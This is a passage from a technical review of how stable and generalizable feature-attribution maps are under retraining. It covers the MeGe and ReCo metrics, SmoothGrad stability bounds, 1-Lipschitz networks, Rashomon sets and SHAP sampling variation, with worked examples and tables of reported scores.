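The theorem concerns the stability of a loss, which neither implies nor follows from the stability of attribution maps, the subject of MeGe. Suppose an image has a single pixel $x$ and two networks compute $f(x)$ and $f(x) + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, so their losses are nearly the same, but their gradients can differ by 10. Conversely, a method that scored each pixel by its closeness to the centre of the image would return the same map for every network. Its MeGe would be 1, the best possible score, even if the networks generalized badly.

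Uniform stability is also a worst case, while MeGe is an average. Bousquet and Elisseeff define an averaged notion that comes closer to it, pointwise hypothesis stability:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\left|\ell(\mathcal{A}_S, z_i) - \ell(\mathcal{A}_{S^{\setminus i}}, z_i)\right|\right] \le \beta$$

This compares the loss on an example under a network that trained on it and one that did not. MeGe makes the same comparison with maps in place of losses. The averaged condition still gives a generalization bound, but a weaker one:

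$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + \sqrt{\frac{M^2 + 12Mm\beta}{2m\delta}}$$

With 50,000 examples and $\beta = 1/m$, this bound allows a gap of 0.051 at $\delta = 0.05$, about twice what the uniform version allows. At $\delta = 0.001$ it allows 0.36, compared with 0.042 for the uniform version. The bound would not apply to MeGe even if attribution maps were losses, because MeGe leaves out every photograph that either network misclassifies.

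The size of the change also differs. With 50,000 photographs and five folds, each network trains on 40,000, and any two networks share 30,000. Turning one training set into the other means replacing 10,000 photographs, and each replacement may change a loss by $2\beta$. If $\beta = 1/40{,}000$, which is small enough for a useful bound, the loss may change by 0.5 in total, which is half its range. An algorithm could therefore meet the theorem's condition and still produce quite different networks for different folds. A single MeGe score also cannot establish that $\beta$ shrinks as $1/m$, because that would take measurements at several dataset sizes.

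Finally, Bousquet and Elisseeff assume a deterministic algorithm that ignores the order of the examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, meets neither condition.

A uniformly stable algorithm has a test loss close to its training loss. By analogy, an attribution map that changes little when a fold is removed from the training data should rest on evidence from many examples, but the theorem does not prove this. Fel later described the MeGe metric as "inspired by algorithmic stability". A high MeGe is an empirical result with no theoretical guarantee.

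### A theorem about maps and training data

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, apply the theory to attribution maps. They compare the plain signed gradient with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. They replace the prediction loss with the Euclidean ($\ell_2$) distance between a network's map and the average map over all training sets of the same size and all random choices in training. Their stability error is the largest expected change in this distance when one training example changes.

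The first result proved is a counterpart of the generalization theorem. On average, the distance between a map and its reference map is greater for new photographs than for training photographs by at most the stability error. No theorem directly justifies MeGe's comparison of seen and unseen photographs, but this one comes closest. It does not imply that the maps are close to their references, since both groups could be equally far away.

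To bound the stability error, Ye and Farnia make several assumptions:

- The network alternates weight matrices with a simple activation function, and both the matrices and the inputs have bounded norms.
- The training loss changes at most $L$ times as fast as the weights, and its gradient at most $b$ times as fast.
- SGD runs for $T$ steps, and step $t$ has a size of at most $c/t$.

With plain SGD, their derivation of $b$ also needs an activation function without kinks, which excludes ReLU. A version of SGD that averages the loss over noisy weights avoids this requirement. Writing $q = bc$, the bounds are

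$$E_{\text{gradient}} \le U = \frac{1+q}{m-1}\,(2cL)^{\frac{1}{1+q}}\; T^{\frac{q}{1+q}}\; \Gamma \qquad\quad E_{\text{SmoothGrad}} \le U \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+q}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $a$ depends only on the norms of the weight matrices, and $\Gamma$ depends on those norms, the size of the inputs and $q$. More noise lowers the SmoothGrad bound, which drops below the plain gradient's bound once $\sigma$ exceeds $a$.

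The reason smoothing helps is Stein's lemma, which rewrites an average of gradients as an average of outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\, f(x+\varepsilon)\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Therefore, if two networks' outputs never differ by more than $\eta$, their SmoothGrad maps differ by at most $\eta/\sigma$. Plain gradients have no such bound. In the one-pixel example, the plain gradients could be 10 apart, but with $\sigma = 0.2$ the SmoothGrad values are at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 apart.

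Noise lowers the theorem's bound less when $q$ is larger. The paper's introduction gives the improvement as a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the theorem gives that factor only as $q$ approaches 0. Doubling the noise lowers the bound by 29 per cent at $q = 1$ and by 7 per cent at $q = 9$. More data also lowers the bound less when $q$ is larger. If the number of passes through the data stays the same, $T$ grows with $m$, and a hundred times more data lowers the bound by a factor of 10 at $q = 1$ but only 1.6 at $q = 9$.

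For deep networks, $q$ may be huge. Under plain SGD, the paper's formula for a network of ten layers, each with a weight norm of 2, allows $b$ to reach about 800 million times the squared input norm. The true value may be far lower, so the bound is useful for showing the direction of an effect rather than its size.

Some of SmoothGrad's gain in stability also comes from the maps shrinking. For their theorem, Ye and Farnia rescale the noisy inputs, which keeps the network's output below some limit $B$. By Stein's lemma, the length of the map is then at most $B/\sigma$. As the noise grows, all maps shrink towards zero, and so do the distances between them, even if the pixels' ranking changes. MeGe measures distance by rank correlation, which ignores size, so the theorem does not bound that distance. On ImageNet, Fel and colleagues measured a slightly lower MeGe for SmoothGrad (0.36) than for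 Saliency (0.40).

### The price of smoothing, and the experiments

Smoothing moves the map away from the network's actual gradient. Ye and Farnia call the distance between the smoothed and the plain map the fidelity error and show that it is at most $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ again depends on the weight norms. The error may be smaller than this bound, and in a linear network it is zero because the gradient is the same everywhere.

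"Fidelity" here means closeness to the plain gradient, which is a narrower standard than how well a map reflects what the network used. In the one-pixel example, the ripple $0.01\sin(1000x)$ dominates the gradient but hardly affects the output. SmoothGrad removes the ripple, which gives it a large fidelity error, but the smoothed value arguably describes the network better.

Ye and Farnia could not test the theorem directly, because that would mean retraining for each changed example. Instead, they trained pairs of ResNets on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As the noise increased, the $\ell_2$ distance between the two networks' maps fell consistently, while their distance from the plain maps rose. Ten networks, each trained on a different tenth of the data, showed the same pattern.

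They also used two measures that are less affected by the shrinkage problem: SSIM, which compares local patterns, and the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels of the two maps (shared pixels divided by all pixels in either group). The results below are averages over 512 test images for two ResNet-50 networks, each trained on its own 500,000 ImageNet images. The noise level was 15 per cent of the pixel range.

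| Method | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | Top-500 overlap, plain | Top-500 overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.127 | 0.221 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap for the plain gradient, so the improvement is more than shrinkage. But at an overlap of 0.122, the two networks still share only about 109 of their top 500 pixels. Grad-CAM's high SSIM reflects its large, smooth patches, but the top pixels of its plain maps overlap slightly less than those of the smoothed gradient. How stable Grad-CAM appears therefore depends on the similarity measure.

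Ye and Farnia conclude that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose, with less for debugging a network and more for learning about the images. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reach a similar conclusion about input stability.

### Explanations that learn from a sample

Generalization also matters for explanations that are themselves fitted to data. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) studies methods that explain a network near an input $x'$ by fitting a simple function $g_{x'}$, such as a linear one, to the network's outputs on nearby examples. If all these functions are fitted to the same finite sample, they can overfit it and describe the network poorly on new examples.

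Li and colleagues bound the average squared error of these approximations on new data:

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on the sample} + O\big(\rho\,\mathcal{R}\ln m\big)$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the Rademacher complexity of the simple functions, a measure of how well they can fit random labels, and it typically falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$. The factor $\rho$ runs from 1, when all the neighbourhoods coincide, to $\sqrt{m}$, when none overlap. In a simple case with 10,000 examples and neighbourhoods that each cover 1 per cent of the data, $\rho$ is 10 and $\rho\mathcal{R}$ is roughly 0.1. With no overlap, $\rho$ is 100 and the product is about 1, which makes the bound too large to be useful. Simple functions fitted to wide neighbourhoods generalize better, but they may fit the data badly. On several small regression datasets, the gap between the two errors mostly narrowed as the neighbourhoods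 widened, as the theorem predicts.

This result is for a fixed network, so it doesn't cover retraining. It also doesn't apply to the seven attribution methods above, because they aren't fitted to a sample of training examples. A companion theorem is closer to the hope behind MeGe. It bounds the network's own test error, and the bound is lower when simple functions approximate the network well over wide neighbourhoods. However, Li and colleagues warn that for images the neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, which would make the bound trivial.

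### Fidelity against robustness

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, treat the conflict between fidelity and robustness as an optimization problem. Their robustness is a form of input stability: it compares the maps of different inputs while the network stays fixed. Fidelity in their main formulation means matching the gradient. For just two similar inputs, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the best maps $e_1$ and $e_2$ minimize

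$$(e_1 - g_1)^2 + (e_2 - g_2)^2 + \lambda\,(e_1 - e_2)^2$$

The first two terms penalize departures from the gradients, and the third penalizes differences between the maps. For example, the function $\max(0, x)$ has gradient 0 at any negative input and 1 at any positive input. For one input of each kind, the best maps are 0 and 1 when $\lambda = 0$, which have perfect fidelity, and ⅓ and ⅔ when $\lambda = 1$. As $\lambda$ grows, both approach ½, which is perfectly robust but wrong for both inputs. All three terms can be zero only if the two gradients are equal, and this is true for every pair of inputs only if the function is linear.

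Tadesse and colleagues solve the full problem, with many inputs and further properties, by treating the gradients as noisy measurements of an unknown smooth function. Their method lets the user set the weights directly, and they argue that adjusting SmoothGrad's noise level is a poor substitute because it does not move the map predictably along the best available trade-offs.

*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* takes the more limited approach of mixing maps from existing methods. For quality measures based on squared error, the mixture's error equals the weighted average of the individual errors minus a term for how much the maps disagree, so the mixture never does worse than that average. On VGG16, an image classifier, weights chosen for robustness gave an average sensitivity of 0.42, compared with 0.64 for weights chosen for fidelity and 0.99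 for Saliency alone. The paper also proves a "generalization bound", but it concerns how many random perturbations are needed to choose the weights well, not training data.

Neither work covers retraining, but the algebra of the two-input formula is the same if $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of two retrained networks for the same photograph. Maps that agree with each other can match both networks only where the networks' gradients agree.

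### What a Lipschitz bound fixes

A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. The length of its gradient at a point is its steepest rate of change there, so that length cannot exceed $L$ either. In a 1-Lipschitz network, every gradient has a length of at most 1, so the plain gradient maps of two such networks can be at most 2 apart in Euclidean distance.

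The order of the pixels is a separate matter. Consider two linear networks with four pixels:

| Pixel | Gradient, network 1 | Rank | Gradient, network 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Top right | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Bottom left | 0.3 | 3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 4 | 0.3 | 3 |

Both gradients have length 0.995, so both networks are 1-Lipschitz. The rank correlation is 0, which gives the largest possible Spearman distance, 1. If the four pixels share the same value $t$ in each image in the data, both networks output $1.7t$ and make identical predictions.

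Dividing a network's output by 100 makes its Lipschitz constant 100 times smaller but leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged. A bound on the Lipschitz constant also doesn't stop the gradient from changing abruptly. The function $0.001\sin(1000x)$ is 1-Lipschitz, yet its gradient swings between −1 and 1 while its output stays within 0.001 of zero.

Fel and colleagues measured higher MeGe scores on 1-Lipschitz networks for most attribution methods. The limit on gradient size cannot by itself explain the increase, which must come from what these networks learn under the constraint or from other differences in their design and training.

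## Experiments with MeGe and ReCo, and the methods they favour

Fel and colleagues tested their scores, MeGe and ReCo, by deliberately damaging networks and checking whether the scores fell. They then used the scores to rank attribution methods and to compare ordinary networks with 1-Lipschitz ones.

The experiments used 175 networks, in 35 sets of five with one network per fold. Fel and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for 50 of the ImageNet classes and the smaller ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, EuroSAT and Fashion-MNIST. They applied the seven attribution methods described earlier, plus random maps as a control. The first preprint, *Representativity & Consistency Measures for Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Fel and Vigouroux, 2020), has no ImageNet results and covers only five of the seven methods, but it includes CIFAR-100 and gives the scores for every level of damage.

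The ResNet-18s were narrow, with 26 to 46 filters in the first layer instead of the standard 64. The five networks in a set had accuracies within about three percentage points of each other. On CIFAR-10 the networks averaged about 78 per cent accuracy, while a standard ResNet-18 with the usual training tricks gets well over 90 per cent, so the CIFAR-10 results come from rather weak networks. Each score comes from a single division of the data into folds, and the preprint's tables have no error bars, so a difference of 0.01 between two methods means little.

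### Damaging the networks on purpose

Fel and colleagues damaged the networks in two main ways. They either added Gaussian noise to the weights in 5, 10 or 30 per cent of a trained network's layers, or trained networks on data in which 5, 10 or 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. If MeGe and ReCo measure something useful, both should fall as the damage increases.

On CIFAR-10 they did. These are the preprint's scores for Grad-CAM and Saliency:

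| Networks | Grad-CAM, MeGe | Grad-CAM, ReCo | Saliency, MeGe | Saliency, ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.723 | 0.637 | 0.449 | 0.151 |
| Noise in 5% of layers | 0.686 | 0.568 | 0.447 | 0.110 |
| Noise in 10% | 0.667 | 0.548 | 0.441 | 0.106 |
| Noise in 30% | 0.588 | 0.422 | 0.401 | 0.037 |
| 5% wrong labels | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.414 | 0.068 |
| 10% wrong labels | 0.627 | 0.531 | 0.404 | 0.049 |
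| 30% wrong labels | 0.531 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.003 |

In the preprint's CIFAR-10 tests, all six methods had lower MeGe and ReCo scores at every level of noise and wrong labels than for undamaged networks. Results on the other datasets were less consistent. On EuroSAT, noise in 5 per cent of the layers raised ReCo for SmoothGrad, Saliency and Gradient times Input by about 0.03 to 0.04. On Fashion-MNIST, SmoothGrad's MeGe dropped from 0.362 to 0.294 with 10 per cent wrong labels, but only to 0.347 with 30 per cent.

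Fel and Vigouroux also tried a third kind of degradation, training on only 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the data. They expected the networks to overfit and MeGe to fall. MeGe did fall for Grad-CAM on all four datasets. But for the other four methods, halving the data raised MeGe on EuroSAT, for example from 0.404 to 0.438 for Integrated Gradients, and raised it slightly on CIFAR-100. Networks trained on half the data should generalize worse, so MeGe does not reliably track generalization for these methods.

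### What the falling scores mean

Fel and colleagues found that μ-fidelity, the correlation between a map's scores and the drop in output when pixels are blacked out, hardly changed when they damaged the networks. They conclude that fidelity measures are not enough to guarantee a trustworthy explanation. Someone who relies on an explained prediction cares whether the network has learned something general, which μ-fidelity does not measure.

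Another reading of the same result is that μ-fidelity worked as it should, and MeGe and ReCo fell because they partly measure the network. Fidelity is about how well a map reflects one network. If wrong labels have taught a network to recognise ships by the water around them, a map that highlights the water is correct, and a measure of the attribution method should give it the highest score.

I̶t̶ The second reading is the better one for anybody choosing an attribution method.

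The preprint uses MeGe to compare families of networks as well as methods, and a score that depends on the network is suited to comparing networks. But because of that dependence, the damage test cannot count as evidence that a high-scoring method gives better maps.

The design of the test may explain part of the fall under noise. If two linear networks have identical weights, and independent random noise with the same variance as the weights is added to each, the correlation between their gradients drops from 1 to about 0.5. Yet the attribution method is unchanged, and the new maps are as accurate as the old ones.

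The preprint's algorithm takes the correct label from the dataset. If that dataset is the corrupted one, a network that has memorised a wrong label counts as right, and a network that never saw the photograph but names its true class counts as wrong. The pair then goes into the disagreement set, although the second network made no mistake.

The test is more useful for finding methods that fail to respond to damage in the networks. On Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients had a MeGe of 0.904 with undamaged networks and 0.890 with networks trained on 30 per cent wrong labels, while Grad-CAM fell from 0.765 to 0.258. The Integrated Gradients score must therefore come mostly from something other than what the networks learned.

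### The ranking on CIFAR-10

The preprint reports four measures for undamaged networks on CIFAR-10. Lower average sensitivity is better because it indicates greater input stability. SHAP, which credits each feature with its average contribution across many combinations of the other features, is used only on this dataset because it takes so much computation.

| Method | MeGe | ReCo | μ-fidelity | Average sensitivity |
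|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.723 | 0.637 | 0.907 | 0.012 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.584 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 2.112 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.552 | 0.088 | 0.101 | 2.579 |
| SHAP | 0.459 | 0.387 | – | – |
| SmoothGrad | 0.457 | 0.154 | 0.305 | 0.024 |
| Saliency | 0.449 | 0.151 | 0.229 | 2.389 |

Grad-CAM ranks first in every comparison. In the 2022 paper, Grad-CAM++ has a ReCo of 0.49 on the same dataset, behind Grad-CAM but ahead of the other methods in this table.

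MeGe and ReCo rank the same method first but order the others differently. Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input come second and third on MeGe but last on ReCo. ReCo and μ-fidelity give the same order for the five methods with a μ-fidelity score, whereas the rank correlation between MeGe and μ-fidelity is only 0.2. ReCo therefore adds nothing to μ-fidelity for choosing among these five methods on CIFAR-10, even though μ-fidelity did not react to damaged networks.

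SmoothGrad, which averages Saliency maps over 60 noisy copies of the image, scored only 0.008 higher than Saliency on MeGe and 0.003 higher on ReCo, but its average sensitivity was about 100 times lower. Smoothing therefore made the maps far more stable against noise in the image but hardly more stable under retraining, at least as measured by rank correlation.

### The recommendation, dataset by dataset

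Fel and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE. The preprint's results for the other three datasets allow a check on the first of these:

| Dataset and score | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Saliency | Gradient times Input | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MeGe | 0.595 | 0.499 | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-100, ReCo | 0.018 | 0.132 | 0.131 | 0.004 | 0.800 |
| EuroSAT, MeGe | 0.404 | 0.415 | 0.410 | 0.412 | 0.667 |
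| EuroSAT, ReCo | 0.309 | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.241 | 0.591 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MeGe | 0.904 | 0.362 | 0.304 | 0.906 | 0.765 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ReCo | 0.369 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.369 | 0.517 |

Grad-CAM has the highest ReCo on every dataset and the highest MeGe on CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT. On Fashion-MNIST it ranks third on MeGe, behind the two methods that multiply by the input. Its ReCo lead is very large on CIFAR-100 and fairly modest on Fashion-MNIST.

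On ImageNet, RISE has the highest ReCo, at 0.59. This result is the best evidence for including RISE in the recommendation, since ImageNet has the largest images and the most varied content of the datasets in the study. It also means no method scores best on every dataset.

The recommendation also depends on the networks being well trained. On CIFAR-100, with noise in 30 per cent of the layers, Grad-CAM had the lowest MeGe of the five methods and Integrated Gradients had the highest. On EuroSAT, with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, Grad-CAM was last on MeGe but still first on ReCo. On Fashion-MNIST, with the same share of wrong labels, Grad-CAM's ReCo was 0.003, compared with 0.17 for Integrated Gradients and 0.08 for SmoothGrad.

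This may count in Grad-CAM's favour. If damaged networks rely on different pixels, a map with high fidelity has to differ between them, and Fel and Vigouroux point out that Grad-CAM's sensitivity to damage agrees with earlier work that randomized a network's weights. But this sensitivity makes the ranking awkward to use, because someone who does not yet know how good a network is cannot tell which method would score best on it.

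### Coarse maps average out noise

The three recommended methods, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE, are also the three that produce coarse, enlarged maps. In the usual adaptation of ResNet-18 to 32 × 32 images, the last feature maps measure 4 × 4. A Grad-CAM map on CIFAR-10 then consists of 16 numbers enlarged to 1,024 pixels, so each number covers a block of 64 pixels.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that two retrained networks use exactly the same evidence, and that each pixel's score is a shared signal with variance 1 plus noise with variance 4 that differs between the networks. The correlation between the two maps is

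$$\frac{1}{1 + 4} = 0.2$$

Now average each map over blocks of 64 pixels. If the signal is constant within a block, it keeps its variance, while the variance of the noise falls to 4/64, and the correlation becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/64} \approx 0.94$$

By the printed formula, MeGe rises from about 0.56 to 0.94 when only the resolution of the map changes, while the networks and the evidence stay the same.

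Chance also slightly raises the scores of coarse maps. The average absolute correlation between unrelated maps is about 0.025 for 1,024 independent pixels and about 0.2 for 16 independent cells.

It is hard to say how much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from the coarseness of its maps. Its μ-fidelity of 0.907 on CIFAR-10 suggests that the maps aren't merely smooth, since a smooth map of the wrong region should not predict so well how far the output drops. Coarseness is also a less convincing explanation for ReCo than for MeGe, because averaging makes the maps in the disagreement set more alike as well. An easy test would be to average the Saliency maps over the same 4 × 4 grid before comparing them. If their scores then came close to Grad-CAM's, resolution would explain most of the lead.

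### Multiplying by the input makes maps alike

Fashion-MNIST shows pieces of clothing on a black background. Gradient times Input always gives this background a score of zero, so two maps of the same picture automatically agree there. Fel and Vigouroux acknowledge that the multiplication removes the scores from part of the image and so reduces the distance between the maps.

The effect can be very large. For example, two networks with nothing in common can get a high MeGe on a picture in which half of the pixels are black. In the version of Gradient times Input with absolute gradients, no score is negative, so the black pixels, which score zero, tie for last place in both maps. The other pixels take the top ranks, in an order that is unrelated between the two maps. The rank correlation is still about 0.86, which gives a MeGe of about 0.87. The reported value for real networks is 0.906, only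 slightly higher.

Signed scores would not have this effect, because the zeros would fall in the middle of the ranking and the remaining pixels would scatter randomly above and below them. The formula for Integrated Gradients produces signed scores, yet its MeGe on Fashion-MNIST is almost the same, at 0.904. Perhaps the software ranked its scores by absolute size too.

Colour photographs contain fewer pure black pixels, but a milder form of the problem remains because bright pixels tend to score higher in both maps. This would explain why these two methods beat SmoothGrad and Saliency on MeGe but lose to them on ReCo for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The input image is the same whether or not the networks agree, so any similarity it adds affects both sets of distances. This raises MeGe without helping to separate the sets, so ReCo is clearly the better score on this point.

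### Which class each map explains

ReCo has its own bias towards methods whose maps differ strongly between classes. Fel and Vigouroux define the map as the scores for the class that the network predicts, so the two maps in a disagreement pair explain different classes.

An extreme case is a network with two classes whose logits are always $z$ and $-z$, so the gradients for the two classes are exact opposites. Saliency drops the sign and returns the same map for both, so the distance between its maps is 0. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad with signed averages return maps with opposite signs, but the distance is still 0 because the Spearman distance ignores the sign of the correlation. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so its two maps highlight non-overlapping parts of the image, and the distance between them is about 0.14 if each part covers half the image.

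The effect should be weaker in a ten-class network, where the logits are not simply negatives of each other. Still, some of Grad-CAM's advantage on ReCo may come from this combination of method and distance. Computing both maps for the correct class would remove the difference in class, though the two networks would still predict different classes.

### 1-Lipschitz networks

Fel and colleagues report that 1-Lipschitz networks reach higher MeGe and ReCo than ordinary networks of similar accuracy, and suggest using them to build predictors that are easier to explain. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad's ReCo was 0.15 for the ResNet-18 and 0.90 for the 1-Lipschitz network. The second score is well above any ReCo that Grad-CAM achieved on any dataset in the preprint.

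The gain from 1-Lipschitz networks does not extend to every method. In the preprint, Grad-CAM's ReCo went from 0.637 to 0.668, which could be chance. In the 2022 paper, the ReCo of Grad-CAM++, one of the three recommended methods, fell from 0.49 to 0.24. Fel and Vigouroux sensibly conclude that the method has to suit the network, and that gradient methods suit 1-Lipschitz networks.

It is unclear whether the Lipschitz constraint caused the improvement, because the two kinds of network also differ in many other ways. The ResNet-18 has 18 weighted layers, with shortcut connections between them. The 1-Lipschitz network has three convolutional layers with 48, 96 and 96 filters, each followed by average pooling, and a final layer that computes the ten logits. It also uses a different activation function, PReLU, which scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero.

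Several of these differences could affect the maps on their own. Average pooling splits the gradient equally among all the pixels in a block, which makes gradient maps smoother, and smooth maps tend to score well. A network with three convolutional layers also has fewer ways to compute the same answer than one with 17, so retrained copies may resemble each other more.

The final layer affects Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. A standard ResNet averages each feature map over all its cells before it computes the logits. Every cell of a feature map therefore has the same influence on a logit, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging the gradient over the cells. The 1-Lipschitz network instead gives each location its own weight. Suppose a pattern raises the logit for "ship" on the left of the picture and lowers it by the same amount on the right. Grad-CAM's average is zero, so it ignores the pattern. Grad-CAM++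 counts only the positive derivatives and highlights the pattern on both sides, including the side where it is evidence against a ship. This difference in the final layer, which is separate from the Lipschitz constraint, could be why the two methods improved little or got worse.

The experiments don't include the same three-layer network trained without the 1-Lipschitz constraint. If SmoothGrad also reached a ReCo near 0.90 on that network, the small architecture would explain the high score. If it stayed near 0.15, the evidence in favour of 1-Lipschitz networks would be much stronger.

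## Other experiments that retrain the network and compare its explanations

When two networks from cross-training have very different maps, the cause could be the data, the random seed or an erratic attribution method. Several researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

### One source of randomness at a time

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained networks in pools of 100. In some pools, the networks differed only in their starting weights. In others, they differed only in the order of the training examples, or only in which random units dropout switched off during training. A fourth kind of pool varied all three, as ordinary training does. With five datasets and four batch sizes, this came to 8,000 networks.

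The experiments used a ResNet-20 for two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a small network with two hidden layers for three tabular datasets. The tabular datasets contain recordings of spoken letters with 617 features, handwritten digits with 64, and synthetic waveforms with 21.

They computed maps with four attribution methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which covers parts of the input and records the change in output) and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP (which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer). To compare two maps, they took the $k$ highest-scoring features of each, $\mathcal{I}_k$, and measured the share in common:

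$$S_k = \frac{\left|\mathcal{I}_k\big(\phi^{(i)}\big) \cap \mathcal{I}_k\big(\phi^{(j)}\big)\right|}{k}$$

They compared maps only for inputs where both networks predict the same class. This set is similar to the agreement set in MeGe, except that the shared prediction may be wrong.

The paper plots the overlaps without tabulating them, but describes a consistent order. Networks that differ in data order or dropout generally share more top features than networks that differ in starting weights. The overlap is also low when everything varies, so the starting weights seem to matter most. The pattern is clear on the tabular data and weaker on the images.

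Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance matches may obscure the differences on CIFAR-10, where the top tenth of a map contains about 307 values. This is doubtful, because two unrelated maps share 10 per cent of their top tenths on average, whether they have 21 features or 3,072. More features only make the overlap vary less around that average.

None of the four methods needs random draws, so the variation must come from the networks. That variation could still be trivial, since two networks with nearly identical outputs can have very different gradients. The occlusion results make this less likely, because occlusion compares outputs, not gradients, and showed the same trends. Apicella and colleagues rightly add that low overlap does not prove that two networks work by different internal mechanisms.

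One weakness of the design is that each pool keeps the sources of randomness it does not vary at a single seed. For example, all the networks in a data-order pool start from the same weights, and different starting weights might have given a different overlap.

### Does a larger Rashomon set mean less agreement?

Networks that perform about equally well on the same task form a Rashomon set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, which shows a crime from four conflicting perspectives, and Leo Breiman brought it into statistics in 2001. *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning* (2025) describes the Rashomon effect as a set of equally plausible accounts with no evidence to favour one of them. For a pool $F$ of trained networks and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the set is

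$$R_\epsilon = \{f \in F : \text{Acc}(f) \ge \text{Acc}^* - \epsilon\}$$

where $\text{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy in the pool. The full Rashomon set would contain every possible network that meets the condition, but nobody can list those.

Apicella and colleagues found that maps do not necessarily agree less when more networks solve the task equally well. On the tabular data, the data-order and dropout pools usually had larger Rashomon sets than the starting-weight pools, but their maps overlapped more. On the images, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.03 let many more networks into the set but hardly changed the overlap.

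This is because the size of the set depends on how much accuracy varies within the pool. On the spoken letters, with a batch size of 32, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 percentage points for networks that differed in starting weights and 0.9 for those that differed in dropout, so fewer networks with different starting weights fell within a fixed distance of the best accuracy. A hundred copies of one network would give the largest possible set and perfect agreement.

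Similar accuracy is also weak evidence of similar behaviour. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy within a pool was at most half a percentage point, but for up to about half of the test images, at least two networks in the Rashomon set predicted different classes. On Fashion-MNIST, the share of such images was typically below 20 per cent.

### Separating the network from the method's own sampling

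SHAP scores are averages over combinations of features. If $d$ is the number of features, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here $v(S)$ is the average output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the rest take values from other rows of the data, called background rows. Computing exact scores requires evaluating every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. The usual software samples combinations, background rows or both, so two runs on the same network can give different scores.

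Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared this sampling variation with the variation from training. For three tree-based models and two neural networks, they varied the training seed with the SHAP settings fixed, then kept one trained model and varied the sample of 100 background rows. The percentages below are for one of the networks, the FT-Transformer. They give the share of SHAP reruns on the same trained network in which the three highest-scoring features changed.

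| Dataset | Rows | Features | Top three changed on rerun | Usually the larger source of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | Training |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | Training |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | SHAP sampling |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | SHAP sampling |

The last column has exceptions for some models on the two small datasets. The split between small and large datasets makes sense, because models trained on more data should resemble each other more, while a sample of 100 background rows remains noisy. Two samples of 100 share about 32 rows when drawn from 313 training rows, as for Diabetes, but almost none when drawn from 36,000. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 background rows lowered the 49 per cent to 19 per cent.

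The comparison between retrained models on German Credit includes some sampling noise, because SHAP used at most 1,024 of the 65,536 combinations of features and the software's seed did not control which ones. The Diabetes result is less affected by this noise, because with eight features SHAP could use all 256 combinations.

With squared Euclidean distances, a researcher could separate the effect of sampling from the effect of retraining by subtraction. If independent reruns on one network give an average squared distance of 0.04, and retrained networks with fresh samples give 0.10, differences between the networks account for the remaining 0.06. This does not work for rank distances, which are not additive in this way. SHAP and RISE both use sampling, and their published MeGe scores do not show how much of the distance came from it.

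Hwang and colleagues also give an example of a stable method with poor accuracy. SHAP can use the centres of clusters in the data as its background instead of randomly drawn rows, and the scores then hardly change between runs. With a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, the top three features differed in 89 per cent of comparisons from those of a reference run with all the training rows, compared with 6 per cent for random rows. Hwang and colleagues point out that changing the background also changes what SHAP estimates, so the 89 per cent is a departure from the reference rather than a plain error rate.

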